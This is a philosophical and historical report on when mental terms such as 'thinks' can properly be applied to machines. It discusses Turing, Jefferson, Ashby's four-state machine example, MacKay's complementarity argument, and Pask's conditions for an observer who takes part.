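# When can a machine be said to think? Underspecified states and the observer's part in ascribing mental states to artefacts

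## What is being asked when a machine is said to think

People say that other people think, believe, want and decide. Philosophers have long asked whether the same can properly be said of a machine. The question became practical in the 1940s because engineers began to build electronic computers and small self-steering vehicles. In Britain, mathematicians, philosophers, a brain surgeon and practitioners of cybernetics, the new study of how animals and machines regulate themselves and exchange signals, took up the question. Two of the cyberneticians, Donald MacKay and Gordon Pask, came to hold that the answer depends partly on how fully an observer can describe the system and how the observer deals with it.

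MacKay used the word "artefact" where others used "machine", because "machine" already suggests a thing with no purposes of its own. The mental vocabulary, made up of words such as "thinks" and "wants", contrasts with the vocabulary of physical states and causes, such as voltages, positions and temperatures.

### Three questions in one

"Can machines think?" combines three questions that call for different kinds of evidence. The first is when people ascribe mental states to an artefact, which a survey or an experiment can answer. The second is when it is useful to do so, for instance because describing the artefact in mental terms helps someone predict or operate it. The third is when the ascription is true.

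Alan Turing (1950) argued in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that common usage cannot settle whether machines think. If usage fixed the meaning of "machine" and "think", he wrote, a Gallup poll could answer the question, which he called absurd. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. That prediction is about how people speak, so neither its success nor its failure would show whether machines think.

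Describing a machine in mental terms can also be useful without being true. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016), a history of early BBC radio talks on machine intelligence, describes a December 1946 broadcast by the mathematician Douglas Hartree. Hartree said that the new computers would be able to test an intermediate result and choose their next step accordingly, and he thought it fair to call this "a limited amount of judgement". But in the same talk he objected to the name "electronic brain", because the programmer had to work out every possible course of action in advance. Much later, the philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory around such uses of mental terms. He called it the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

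A machine's own words do not settle the question of truth either. *Can Machines Think*, a philosophical paper that cites the debate of those years, imagines a machine that repeats "I feel toothache". Listeners would not take the sentence as seriously as they would from a person, and might suppose the machine had a gramophone record inside.

### The years of the "electronic brain"

British newspapers were calling the planned computers "brains" before any of them worked. *The Times* ran the headline "An Electronic Brain" on 1 November 1946, and the main British machines, at Manchester, Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory, began operating between 1949 and 1951.

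Over the same period the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built his "tortoises". As Jones describes them, each was a battery-powered vehicle, not a computer, with a driving motor, a steering motor and a photocell. Left alone, it wandered in loops. When the photocell picked up a lamp, the tortoise headed for it, then turned away as it came close. When it struck an obstacle, it shuffled back and forth until it was free. This is a simple form of feedback, in which each movement changed the light that reached the photocell, and the light changed the next movement. The tortoises often surprised people who knew every component, although their behaviour was usually easy to explain afterwards.

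The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson was not impressed, and said on the radio in September 1949 that a real tortoise would find a mechanical one "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". That June, in a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons called "The Mind of Mechanical Man", he had argued that no one could agree that machine equals brain until a machine wrote a sonnet or composed a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt. The machine must "not only write it but know that it had written it", and signals that merely imitated pleasure or grief would not count.

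Jefferson and Turing both worked at Manchester and argued in person. The minutes of a discussion there in late 1949, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, record that Jefferson admitted that the respiratory system is mechanical but refused to say the same of the mind. Turing remarked that one may "play about" with a machine and get the result one wants without knowing why. Goncalves (2020) argues that Turing's test grew out of this controversy, in which Hartree and the chemist Michael Polanyi were the other main opponents.

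Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he proposed replacing it with a test based on a parlour game. In the game, an interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which by putting typed questions to both. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often as before. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

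Turing replied to Jefferson that his demand, taken strictly, applies to people as well. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, then the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. In practice, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing added that examiners already use something like the game when they question candidates aloud to find out whether they understand a subject or have learnt it parrot fashion. The reply is a good one as far as evidence goes, since behaviour is also our only evidence that other people think. But it leaves open whether there is more to thinking than behaviour, as Jefferson had insisted there is.

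### States, black boxes and simplified models

MacKay and Pask approached the question through the description of systems. The basic terms are easiest to learn from W. Ross Ashby's 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Ashby defines a state as any condition of a system that an observer can recognise if it occurs again. A state description is a list of the values of chosen variables, meant to identify the system's state. Examples are latitude and longitude for a ship's position, and pressure, temperature, cloud and humidity for the weather. A system is determinate, or deterministic, if under constant conditions each state always leads to the same next state.

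Ashby pointed out that "every material object contains no less than an infinity of variables". A pendulum has a length and a position, but also a temperature, a crystalline structure and a film of bacteria. Nobody studies all of these, so Ashby used "system" to mean a list of variables that someone has chosen, and the same object can yield many systems.

He used a pendulum to show what happens when the list of variables is incomplete. An experimenter draws it 30° to one side, lets go, and notes its angle every quarter of a second. It goes from 30° to 10°, and then to 24° on the far side. The experimenter then holds it at 10° and releases it, and a quarter of a second later it is at 3°. The same angle has led to two different successors. The fault lies in describing the pendulum by its angle alone, so a finer protractor would not help. Once the description includes the speed of swing, each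 state has one successor.

Often the observer cannot look inside the machine. Ashby calls such a system a black box. One of his examples is a secret, sealed bomb-sight that had gone wrong, which engineers had to assess without opening. The investigator works the levers, reads the dials and keeps a record. Everything anyone can learn about the box with those levers and dials is a rearrangement of that record.

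Even when observers can see inside a brain or an economy, it has far too many states to list, so they use a simplified model that treats several distinct states as one. Such a model can be sound. Someone who knows only that odd times odd gives odd, and that every other combination gives even, knows very little about multiplication, but can always work out whether a product is odd or even from whether its factors are. Other ways of merging states destroy this regularity.

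### A machine with four states

A machine with four states, a, b, c and d, shows the difference. It steps through them in order, with no randomness, and then returns to a.

Two people watch the machine through different gauges. Ann's gauge reads "odd" when it is in a or c, and "even" when it is in b or d. Ben's gauge reads "early" when it is in a or b, and "late" when it is in c or d. Both gauges work without error.

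| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | a | b | c | d | a | b | c | d |
| Ann reads | odd | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd | even |
| Ben reads | early | early | late | late | early | early | late | late |

Ann sees odd and even alternate without exception, so she can predict every step and will call the machine deterministic.

Ben cannot predict the next reading from the present one. When his gauge shows "early", the machine may be in a, and the next reading will be "early" again, or in b, and it will be "late". A reading of "late" also leaves the next one open. Over a long run, he finds that each reading repeats half the time and changes half the time, as it would with a fair coin. He may well conclude that the machine works by chance.

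Ben has chosen the wrong variable. Better measurement would not help him, because his gauge already tells early from late perfectly. His description is no coarser than Ann's, since both sort four states into two pairs, but only Ann's pairs happen to follow one another in a fixed order.

The machine is unpredictable to Ben only while he relies on his present reading alone. He can borrow Ann's gauge, since the two readings together identify the state exactly ("odd" and "early" can only mean a). Or he can keep a record of his own readings. An "early" that follows a "late" must be a, so another "early" will come next. An "early" that follows an "early" must be b, so "late" will come next.

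With the second remedy, Ben has to consult the past to predict the machine, so he may naturally say that it "remembers" how long it has been in the early half. Someone who can see all four states has no need for the word. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* makes this point about memory with the example of a friend's dog that cringes when a car goes by. The visitor is puzzled until the friend explains that a car ran over the dog six months earlier. Ashby argued that we say the dog has a memory of the accident to make up for what we cannot observe of its present state. On his account, memory is a relation between a system and an observer, and only partly a property of the system. It is much less clear whether the same is true of believing or wanting, since those words seem to do more than stand in for a missing variable.

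A machine can also be unpredictable when a complete description of it exists. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried. The program was short and deterministic, and Turing knew the rule, but other people could not work it out.

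### Two conditions

The first of the two conditions from British cybernetics is that no fixed list of relevant states captures the system. This goes beyond the difficulty that Ben or Turing's challengers faced. Ben lacked one variable, which anyone who knew the machine could have given him. A system is underspecified when the observer cannot settle which variables or functions are relevant, however precisely they can measure. This might matter to the mental vocabulary because, where a complete list of states predicts everything a thing will do, talk of what it wants looks like a convenience that a better-informed observer could drop.

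The second condition is that the observer must deal with the system as a participant. An external observer affects the system as little as possible, like the biologist in Ashby's book who lays a piece of meat near an ants' nest and then leaves everything alone. A participant observer learns about a system by acting on it and being affected by it, as people do in conversation. The distinction is not sharp, since, as Ashby noted, anyone who experiments on a black box is temporarily coupled to it, and the two form a single system with feedback.

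This report tests these conditions on eight cases, from an artefact that MacKay imagined to present-day language models. Either condition is unnecessary if mental vocabulary properly applies to some artefact that fails it, such as a device whose workings everyone understands completely. The two together are insufficient if some artefact meets both and still does not think. The answer may differ between the three questions, because a condition can explain why people start to talk of a machine's wishes without making that talk true.

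Turing's game already separates the conditions to some extent. The interrogator chooses each question in light of the last answer, and so takes part, if only to reach a verdict. The machine, however, is a digital computer, which moves between definite states according to a table. Turing put the number of states of the computer then running at Manchester at about 2 to the power 165,000. A complete description of the machine's state therefore exists, at least in principle, but it may not pick out the variables that matter to the interrogator.

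## MacKay's artefact that could pass any stated test

Donald MacKay was a physicist at the University of London. He wrote his doctoral thesis on analogue computers, which represent numbers by continuous quantities such as voltages. *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay* (Norman, 2004) portrays a man who disliked speculation and whose motto was "When short of data, keep mind open, and mouth shut." MacKay therefore began by asking, as an engineer would, how far someone could get in building an artefact with the features that people take as evidence that others have minds.

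MacKay (1953) gave a non-technical answer in *From Mechanism to Mind*. He delivered it as a lecture in November 1952 to the Victoria Institute, a philosophical society with Christian interests. The Institute printed the lecture with other people's objections and his replies.

### From a thermostat to a machine that chooses words

The simplest machine in the lecture is a thermostat. A heater warms a room until the mercury in a thermometer reaches a preset level and opens a switch, which cuts off the heat. When the room cools, the mercury falls and closes the switch again. If someone raises the preset level, the heater comes on and the room settles at the new temperature. MacKay called such systems goal-seeking because feedback from the room drives them to reduce the gap between the present state and the preset one. Guided missiles pursue a dodging target in the same way, detecting how far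 off the target is, calculating what to try next, and steering accordingly.

Reasoning takes more than this, but MacKay thought that known techniques could supply it. A designer gives every fact a binary code number, in which each digit answers yes or no to a standard question, as in twenty questions. The machine can then use arithmetic to draw a conclusion from several facts. Such a machine could play chess or hold a conversation on a narrow subject. It would still be deterministic by MacKay's test, because two identical copies, given identical information, would always do the same thing.

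A designer could make this machine less rigid by adding some chance to it. MacKay was more interested in starting with a machine that acts at random and gradually adding order. He asked his audience to imagine a large typewriter with 5,000 keys, each of which prints a whole English word. Some mechanism punches the keys at random, so the output is meaningless. The designer then weights the chances so that they depend on the words already printed. After "eaten my", for example, words for food become more likely.

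Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 5,000 words name foods. Without weighting, a food word follows "eaten my" one time in fifty. If the machine makes each food key 200 times as likely as each non-food key, a food word follows about four times in five. Chance still decides which food it is, and sometimes selects a word that doesn't name a food.

Working out all these weights by hand would take a huge amount of labour, so MacKay proposed that the machine acquire them itself by a kind of natural selection. Each time it prints a sequence, it receives a signal indicating whether the sequence made sense, and it raises or lowers the probability of that sequence accordingly. Someone could most easily provide these signals by sitting beside the machine, as one would with a child, but the machine could also extract them from a large supply of English text. (Present-day language models likewise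 begin their training by learning from text which words tend to follow which.) If the machine also received information from its surroundings, its sentences could become relevant as well as meaningful. A device that Gordon Pask grew from metal threads, discussed later, also learned by making trials and keeping the successful ones.

MacKay was interested in what was possible in principle, and did not expect anyone to build an artefact comparable with the brain, which he said had about ten billion elements. In *Mind-like Behaviour in Artefacts*, he gives the abstract of a paper he had presented in November 1950, which describes an artefact that could do more than the word-printer. He proposed that a signal's meaning to the artefact is the spread of probabilities it sets up over the artefact's possible responses. Some of those responses are internal and change the artefact's representation of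 how things stand. The artefact could also discover regularities in what it receives, give them names of its own and form new hypotheses. Its choices would be "statistically reasonable yet individually unpredictable in principle".

Unpredictability of this kind does not make a system underspecified. The builder of the word-printer can list everything that matters to its behaviour, namely the keys, the preceding words and the current weights, but cannot predict which key will come next. An artefact that forms new categories is a harder case, because a list of its categories would go out of date, although a list of its valves and wires would not.

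### A stated test is a specification

MacKay argued that anyone who exactly describes a test for machines has already described, in principle, a machine that would pass it. This was his general reply to doubters, who often named something they believed no machine would ever do.

Suppose a critic says that no machine could take offence, and an engineer asks what the critic would look for. The critic answers that the machine would have to give shorter replies and refuse small favours after an insult, and slowly return to its usual manner after an apology. The engineer adds each of these requirements to the design. If the critic then objects that the machine could not tell an insult from friendly teasing, the engineer asks what the difference is. Either the critic can explain it, and the explanation also becomes part of the design, or the critic has not yet stated a test.

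MacKay's argument covers only tests that someone can put into words, but people can often recognise things they cannot define. Most of us can tell teasing from insult without being able to give a rule, and the interrogator in Turing's game reaches a verdict without listing any criteria. For such tests, MacKay would have to rely on the artefact learning from the person beside the word-printer, who can mark a sentence as sense or nonsense without explaining why. That may well work, but his argument does not guarantee it.

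The argument is also slightly too strong even for stated tests. Turing proved in 1936 that no computing machine can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. This test is exact, and no such machine can pass it. The problem for MacKay is small, because nobody has shown that people can pass it either.

H. Martyn Cundy, who sent in written comments on the lecture, found the whole argument trivial. If we decide in advance what a machine must do to resemble a person, he wrote, then of course we can imagine a machine that does it. We might record everything that happened to an actual person and play it back. MacKay answered that behaviour includes dialogue, and that Cundy would be disappointed if he asked the artefact a question and got a recorded answer to a different one. This reply rules out a recording of a single life, but not an unimaginably large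 table that lists a suitable reply to every conversation of a given length. Such a table could pass a stated test of conversation, yet few people would say that looking up entries in it was thinking. So it matters whether a test covers only a machine's output or also its internal workings.

MacKay did not conclude that an artefact that passed every stated test would have a mind. He thought there might be features of human personality that nobody could ever specify, and on whether an artificial personality could be fully human he gave the Scottish verdict of "Not proven". Any obstacle would lie in our knowledge of psychology, not of machines. He also granted that "it is conscious" cannot be deduced from "it behaves in every way as if it were conscious". But he warned, much as Turing did in his reply to Jefferson, that anyone who frames a test strict enough to exclude the artefact may fail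 it themselves in the eyes of everyone else.

### What a machine does and how it does it

*Can Machines Think*, which the Manchester philosopher W. Mays published in *Philosophy* in 1952, attacks Turing, but its main objection applies to MacKay too. Mays wrote that what matters about a machine is "not what it does, but how it does it". A man may pick the Derby winner by sticking a pin into a newspaper, and nobody infers that he studied the form. Similarly, a logical machine may reach a correct conclusion by listing every combination of its premises and striking out the inconsistent ones, which is only sorting.

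MacKay had an answer to part of this, since he claimed that an artefact could meet any test specified "in terms of its internal or external activity". If Mays can say how thinking proceeds, a designer can build that as well. This still leaves experience, because Mays held that there are private psychological events and that words such as "enjoy" refer to them. Someone may truly say that a tooth hurts although the dentist finds nothing wrong with it, so the statement about pain does not mean the same as the statement about the tooth. If Mays is right, no specification of activity captures everything that mental words mean.

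MacKay had conceded much of this when he said that nobody can deduce consciousness from behaviour. But Mays wanted to keep psychological words out of descriptions of machines altogether, whereas MacKay wanted to leave the question open. Mays was right that being directly aware of one's own mind does not rule out indirect knowledge of other people's. But he then needed to explain why similar indirect evidence should count for nothing with an artefact.

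Mays also argued that calculating machines think only "by proxy", because people must program them and interpret the marks they produce. The word-printer is open to this objection because, in its simplest version, the person sitting beside it decides what makes sense. Learning from text does not wholly remove the difficulty, since people wrote the text. MacKay's suggestion that the artefact should also respond to its surroundings is a better reply, because its words would then have some connection with things it detects for itself.

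### The person and the box of wires

MacKay thought that people who make fun of the idea of a mass of wireless valves falling in love are relying on a bad comparison. A man's nerve cells do not fall in love when he does. The box of valves corresponds to what a surgeon sees on the operating table, and only a personality that the box "mediates" could correspond to the man. Asked what he meant by "personality", MacKay said that it was roughly what we refer to when we say "he" as opposed to "his body". Norman reports that in 1951 MacKay had likewise compared searching for a soul in some part of the nervous system to looking for triangularity in the individual dots of a triangular pattern.

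This removes a bad objection to the idea that artefacts can think, but it gives no reason to believe that they do. We know human beings as people before we learn about their nerve cells, whereas with an artefact we start from the valves and dispute whether there is anyone for the mental words to describe.

Gordon Barnes, a member of the audience, described a series that begins with MacKay's artefact, continues through machines with less and less complex behaviour down to a thermostat, and ends with a cork bobbing about a mean level in water. He argued that anyone who applies mental concepts to the artefact must either accept panpsychism, the view that everything has some kind of mind, or say where in the series the difference arises.

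MacKay called the dilemma illusory. We can tell a bearded chin from a beardless one without saying at which hair a beard begins. As a reply about boundaries this is correct, since a series of small steps can connect two things that differ greatly. Yet with beards we know what there is more of as we go along the series. MacKay did not tell Barnes what plays the part of hair, and so the reply leaves open where a thermostat belongs. (The computer scientist John McCarthy would later argue for ascribing beliefs even to thermostats.)

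Barnes also said that we do not infer other people's feelings by argument, because a small child knows that its mother is angry long before it can reason by analogy. He wondered whether anyone who knew that the artefact consisted of valves and wires would intuitively believe that it had a personality. MacKay agreed about the child. In practice, he wrote, we "resonate" with other people in dialogue, and would want evidence before we disbelieved in their experience. But he could not see why the material of someone's body should be relevant. This exchange shifts the question from what the artefact can do to how another person deals with it.

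### Two complete descriptions of one thing

MacKay gave a general account of how a thing could be both a mechanism and a person. An algebra problem written on a page can be described in terms of ink or in terms of algebra. The ink description is exhaustive in the sense that removing all the ink would leave nothing on the page, but it does not exclude the algebra. MacKay called such descriptions complementary.

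MacKay's later talk *Man as a Mechanism* (1960) uses the example of a ship signalling to the shore with a lamp. A physicist can describe the flashes so fully that someone else could reproduce them exactly. A trained signaller detects no extra light, but reads from the same flashes that the ship is in trouble. Concluding that the message is "nothing but" flashes is a mistake MacKay nicknamed "nothing-buttery". The flashes embody the message rather than cause it, because the two are not separate events. The same message could take another form, such as ink, but nobody can change the message without changing whatever embodies it. MacKay thought that deciding was related to the accompanying brain activity in a similar way.

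If MacKay was right, a complete list of an artefact's physical states would not show that it does not think, and a gap in the list would not show that it does. Norman quotes the end of MacKay's 1952 paper "Mentality in Machines", where he compares people who search for something that mechanism cannot explain with believers who find God only in what physics has left unexplained. MacKay thought both groups assume that a complete physical explanation leaves nothing else to say.

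### How to tell a complement from a contradiction

C. D. Curling accepted MacKay's conclusions but asked how we decide which description to use. Physicists know when to speak of particles and when of waves, and he asked whether we know when to speak of persons. MacKay had said that we use personal language because "it makes more sense to do so", and Curling doubted whether that was enough. MacKay replied that Curling had found the real problem, and that there was not yet a rigorous way to tell complementary statements from contradictory ones. This left his argument incomplete, because without some such rule anyone could defend a pair of conflicting claims by calling them complementary.

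The philosopher Peter Alexander made a related criticism in *Mind* in 1956, largely with science and religion in view. As Norman explains it, Alexander held that two descriptions of a situation may be either alternative or complementary. Alternative descriptions deal with the same features and can in principle be translated into each other, so we need only one of them. Complementary descriptions each deal with features that the other cannot cover. MacKay seemed to treat the two descriptions as both alternative and complementary, since he said that they concerned the very same data and that both were necessary.

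In his reply, MacKay rejected the idea that a situation is a bundle of separate features. A projection of a solid figure onto a horizontal plane includes every point but doesn't show the figure's height, which a projection onto a vertical plane would show. So a description can cover everything in one sense and still omit something important. The analogy answers Alexander's charge of inconsistency, but it is less helpful with artefacts. We can walk round a solid figure and see that it has height, but we are still trying to find out whether the artefact has the further dimension.

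In *Complementarity and the Relation Between Science and Religion*, Bedau thought that others could use the term "complementarity" meaningfully only if they stayed close to the sense the physicist Niels Bohr gave it when he introduced it in the 1920s to deal with quantum physics. Bohr's complementary descriptions come in pairs, for example, while MacKay allowed any number. Much of this is a dispute about terminology. But MacKay (1974) accepted the need for criteria, and asked how to stop complementarity from becoming a "fashionable escape gate from intellectual integrity".

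MacKay's criteria for complementary descriptions, as Norman gives them, are that the descriptions refer to the same thing, that each could in principle be exhaustive, and that they assert different things because their concepts depend on mutually exclusive standpoints or contexts. Ann and Ben described the four-state machine differently, but one observer can read both of their gauges at once, so their descriptions supplement each other and are not complementary in MacKay's sense.

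The criteria show how a mental description could be true alongside a complete physical one, but they do not establish whether an artefact thinks. MacKay acknowledged in his reply to Alexander that proving two descriptions complementary does not prove either valid, so he needed a separate account of when mental words apply.

### The conditions of 1962

*The Use of Behavioural Language to Refer to Mechanical Processes* (MacKay, 1962) describes an artefact that could pass any stated test. Norman quotes the paper at length and reproduces a chart from it, outlined below.

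| | Mechanical description | Personal description |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | A brain and body, which grew, carries signals and organises behaviour that indicates thinking and feeling | Joe, who thinks, feels, hopes and fears |
| Artificial | An automaton, which someone constructed, and which carries signals and organises behaviour of the same kind | ? |

On this chart, experiments could not confirm the claim that machines can think. MacKay called the claim "talking nonsense", for the same reason that it is nonsense to say that a mass of nerve cells is afraid. A better question for the engineer is whether anyone could replace the question mark by building something that we would have to describe in mental terms.

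MacKay set two requirements. First, the physical situation must support "an underspecified state-description showing appropriate behavioural features", meaning the observable signs of thinking, hoping and so on. Second, the people judging must be rationally able and willing to enter into an interactive relationship with the artefact. He connected this with the contrast, much discussed at the time, between addressing someone as "Thou" and dealing with an object.

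He used a light switch to explain incomplete specification. We can say that the switch may be either on or off at a certain moment only if we leave out when someone last turned it on and when someone last turned it off. Once we add those times, only one position is possible. An agent needs options to choose between, so a description that leaves just one outcome has no place for a choice. Norman stresses that the missing details may still appear in another description of the same thing.

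Read this way, the requirement is weak. It concerns how much a description includes, and almost anything, including the light switch, meets it if described loosely enough. The switch still does not count as a thinker, because it shows none of the appropriate behaviour. It is also not underspecified in the stronger sense, because everyone knows which variables matter.

MacKay's wording of the requirement about interaction suggests something stronger. When we enter into the relationship, he wrote, the situation acquires "some of our own necessary unspecifiableness-to-ourselves". Someone talking with an artefact affects what it does next, and its replies affect them. To describe the situation completely, they would have to include their own state, and making the description would change that state. Norman notes that in an earlier paper MacKay had taken from Karl Popper the point that no predictor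 can exactly predict a system that includes itself, because it would need the prediction before it could calculate the prediction's effects. MacKay also developed an argument, included in the 1962 paper, about people who learn of a prediction of their own choices. An observer who does not interact with the system faces no such barrier, and could in principle fully specify even a normally functioning human body.

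This makes one condition depend on the other, since the participant's involvement makes their description incomplete. But involvement alone cannot distinguish things that have minds. Someone who keeps adjusting a thermostat and responding to the warmth also belongs to the system they would have to describe. MacKay's point explains why a participant cannot treat a conversation as fully specified, but it does not show that the artefact has a mind. Most of the evidence for that has to come from signs in the artefact's behaviour.

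Norman tests the conditions on an invented golfer, Fiona, who calls her favourite club Buster and says it is grouchy at the first tee and petrified of water. To talk this way, she has to imagine that the club behaves like a person and can have a relationship with her. Her remarks make sense and may add to her enjoyment of the game, but the club is not afraid. This is why MacKay's requirements that the behaviour occur "in practice" and that the judges be rational matter. Without them, the conditions would identify only when it is meaningful to talk in mental terms, not when it is correct.

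Even an artefact that behaved in all the appropriate ways would not compel anyone to treat it as a person. MacKay wrote that the decision involves "a blend of deduction and commitment", and that no evidence could logically convince someone who still held back. He thought such a person suffered from "a failure of nerve". His 1952 lecture had been milder, recommending "reverent agnosticism" about whether an artefact could be conscious. If no evidence can settle the matter, it is hard to see why holding back would be timid any more than going ahead would be rash.

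We also have more than dialogue to go on with other people. In his comments on the lecture, Cundy wrote that he inferred others could reason because they were "in all other points the same kind of object" as himself. This is one possible answer to MacKay, who had asked Barnes why the composition of a body should be relevant. Each of us knows of one case in which a human body goes with experience, and other people have bodies of the same kind with the same sort of history. An artefact of copper and glass lacks that similarity, however well it talks. The difference is a reason to doubt that the artefact has experience, though not proof that it has none, so such doubt need not be simply a lack of nerve.

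## Pask's conditions for a machine that an observer can say thinks

Gordon Pask, who ran a small research company in London, asked how someone who deals with an artefact comes to treat it as similar to themselves, not whether the artefact has the same kind of body as a person. He answered in *Physical Analogues to the Growth of a Concept*, a paper for a 1958 symposium on the mechanisation of thought at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington. Pask set eight requirements, compared with the two that MacKay published four years later. Five apply to any scientific observer and three to an observer who takes part.

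### What someone reports by saying "thinking"

Pask claimed that a person who says a system is thinking is reporting that they took part in something with it, and that someone who has only recorded what the system did does not need the word "thinking". His examples were a sonata, and a horse and rider.

A microphone can capture every change of air pressure during a sonata, but a listener who calls a phrase hesitant is reporting that, as they followed the music, they expected a note and had to wait for it. Riding a horse is a better example because the influence runs both ways. When a rider shifts their weight, the horse changes its stride, which throws the rider slightly forward. The rider learns from many such exchanges that the horse is nervous of water. An onlooker could measure the stride more accurately and still not know how to get the horse across a stream.

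The claim is too strong as a description of how people talk. We say that Newton thought about the moon, although none of us ever dealt with him. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that we can say this of Newton because we have dealt with other people and could have dealt with him if we had been there. Pask's conditions suit the weaker claim equally well, since they describe what a system must be like for anyone to take part with it.

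### The eight conditions

Any scientific observer, including one who only watches, needs the first five:

1. The observer knows what parts make up the system.
2. The system keeps changing.
3. Its changes are consistent enough for the observer to recognise patterns in them.
4. The number of these patterns is finite, so that an observer with limited powers can cope with them.
5. The behaviour is not trivial.

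A participant needs three more:

6. The system responds to what the participant does.
7. The dealings change the system, so that it responds differently afterwards.
8. The system makes interaction worth what it costs the participant.

The first five conditions exclude very little. A statue fails because it does not change, and a hidden chess player inside a cabinet would break the rule about known parts, but a steam engine or a river might pass. These conditions establish only that a system is fit to study and do not concern minds.

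Something can meet one of conditions six and seven without meeting the other. A piano responds to every touch, but an hour of playing barely changes it. Wet clay keeps the mark of every finger but does not respond. A horse both responds and learns, as does a person in conversation.

Condition eight, which is less obvious, is that participants give up some of what makes an observation scientific. Once they have acted on a system, they can no longer say what it would have done if left alone, and a colleague who interacts with it differently may end up with a different system. Nobody would accept these losses if they could learn the same things by watching.

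Pask's Musicolour, a machine from the early 1950s, illustrates what the participant's conditions involve. As the later cybernetician Ranulph Glanville describes it, Musicolour projected coloured lights to accompany musicians and computed a model of their performance as they played. If they played so repetitively that the model no longer needed changing, the machine began to depart from it, which unsettled the musicians and pushed them to try something new. Glanville says that the machine "became bored", and that the players came to regard it as another performer in the band.

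Musicolour responded to the players, its interactions with them changed its model, and they evidently found it worth playing with. But it was an electrical device whose designer knew what each part was for, so it does not obviously meet the requirement for the machine's material that Pask went on to derive from condition eight.

### Reference frames

The derivation needs the idea of a reference frame, which Pask used in 1958 and explained more fully in *The Natural History of Networks* (Pask, 1960). He defined it as a body of knowledge whose statements are related in a common language, and which determines what those who adopt it should ask about a system. Physicists looking at a living creature will mostly agree with one another about what to measure, while biologists will agree among themselves on something else.

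Pask contrasted two kinds of observer. One, the "specialized observer", corresponds to what this report calls the external observer. This observer assumes that there is a fixed truth about how the system works and tries to reach it by combining the results of many experiments. No single experiment reveals enough, because the observer can distinguish only a limited number of states. Combining the results requires a rule, and such a rule exists only within a single reference frame, so the observer has to choose one frame and stay in it.

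The "natural historian" is a participant who does not assume that the truth about the system stays fixed, and who adopts whatever standards of relevance keep the interaction going. Pask's example is an elephant trainer, who feeds the animal at one stage and entices it at another. To a specialized observer, the trainer seems to skip illogically between unrelated models. The trainer ends up with advice such as "Give it a bun if its trunk is drooping" or a suggestion to pat the elephant on the head every day.

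Heating a gas and squeezing it both change its volume. One law relates temperature, pressure and volume, so if we know what each change does separately, we can calculate what they do together. A bun and a pat may both help to bring an elephant to its feet, but no law gives the effect of two buns and half a pat. Pask concluded that the trainer "cannot say anything precise" about how elephants work, and can comment only on dealings with them.

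Whether two frames are incomparable depends on what is known at the time. People once measured heat with thermometers and motion with rulers and clocks, and had no way to combine the results. In the nineteenth century, the kinetic theory of gases connected the two by explaining temperature through the motion of molecules. Pask allowed for such cases, and wrote that it was always possible that a new rule would relate quantities that earlier observers could not compare.

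### The roulette wheel and the economy

A system can look as if it works by chance for two quite different reasons, which the 1958 paper separates.

With a roulette wheel, we know what to measure but cannot measure it accurately enough to be sure where the ball will land. The result depends largely on the speeds of the wheel and the ball and the moment of release, but a small error in measuring any of these grows with each bounce. Better instruments would reduce the uncertainty, and gamblers have smuggled small computers into casinos for this purpose.

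We do not know which variables are relevant to an economy or a brain, a condition that Pask called "badly specified". Someone forecasting the price of bread, for example, can measure the harvest, wages and the cost of fuel. But if a rumour of war then makes people hoard flour, or a fashionable diet halves demand, the variable that matters most is one the forecaster did not measure, and a more accurate figure for the harvest would not help.

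The difference also affects how well statistics can predict a system's behaviour. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, so in 3,700 spins of a fair wheel each number comes up about 100 times, and the next 3,700 spins will give roughly the same counts. Nobody can predict a single spin, but the probabilities stay the same, and a casino can rely on them to make a profit. Pask noted in 1960 that an observer can always fit a model of chance to a steady process like this. But some systems, often those that psychologists and sociologists study, never become steady within one reference frame, however long the observer watches. Their past frequencies are therefore also a poor guide to future ones.

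Ben's problem with the four-state machine was less serious, because the variable he was missing would have remained the right one after he found it. With a badly specified system, a list of variables that works today may fail next month.

On Pask's account, adding a source of noise to a machine would not bring it any closer to thinking, just as chance did not make MacKay's word-printer underspecified.

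### From a condition on the observer to a condition on the material

Pask turned condition eight, which is about the demands on the participant, into a specification that an engineer could build to. Taking part is demanding, so it is worthwhile only where watching fails. Watching succeeds if each part of the system has a fixed function, because an external observer can then identify the functions one at a time, list them, and describe the whole system in a single reference frame. So a system worth interacting with must have no region or element with a fixed function.

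Engineers ordinarily aim for the opposite. Pask used the example of a valve, the component that amplified electrical signals in early computers. If a valve also responds to warmth or vibration, its designer treats those responses as faults. Because parts are designed this way, someone can point to a part of a computer and say what it does.

In a self-organizing system, which changes its own structure, the "faults" may become the working parts. Suppose such a system first keeps its members distinct by marking each with its own chemical, much as a body marks its cells with proteins. Later it develops a better method, separating them in space and connecting them with fibres. A chemist could describe the earlier method and an anatomist the later one, but neither has a measurement that covers both, and neither has "individuality" as a variable. A natural historian would see at once that both methods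 do the same job. Pask concluded that no one can build a purely electrical, mechanical or chemical model of a self-organizing system, because any physical version will use all three kinds of process to some degree. He grew a device from metal threads to illustrate this.

The derivation has a gap. It is true that an observer can, in principle, discover a fixed function, but it does not follow that any actual observer will manage it. Turing's baffling program for sixteen-figure numbers ran on components with perfectly definite functions. An observer may therefore fail to specify a system although every part of it has one job. (Turing's program does not become any more rewarding to someone who takes part, so it would still fail condition eight.)

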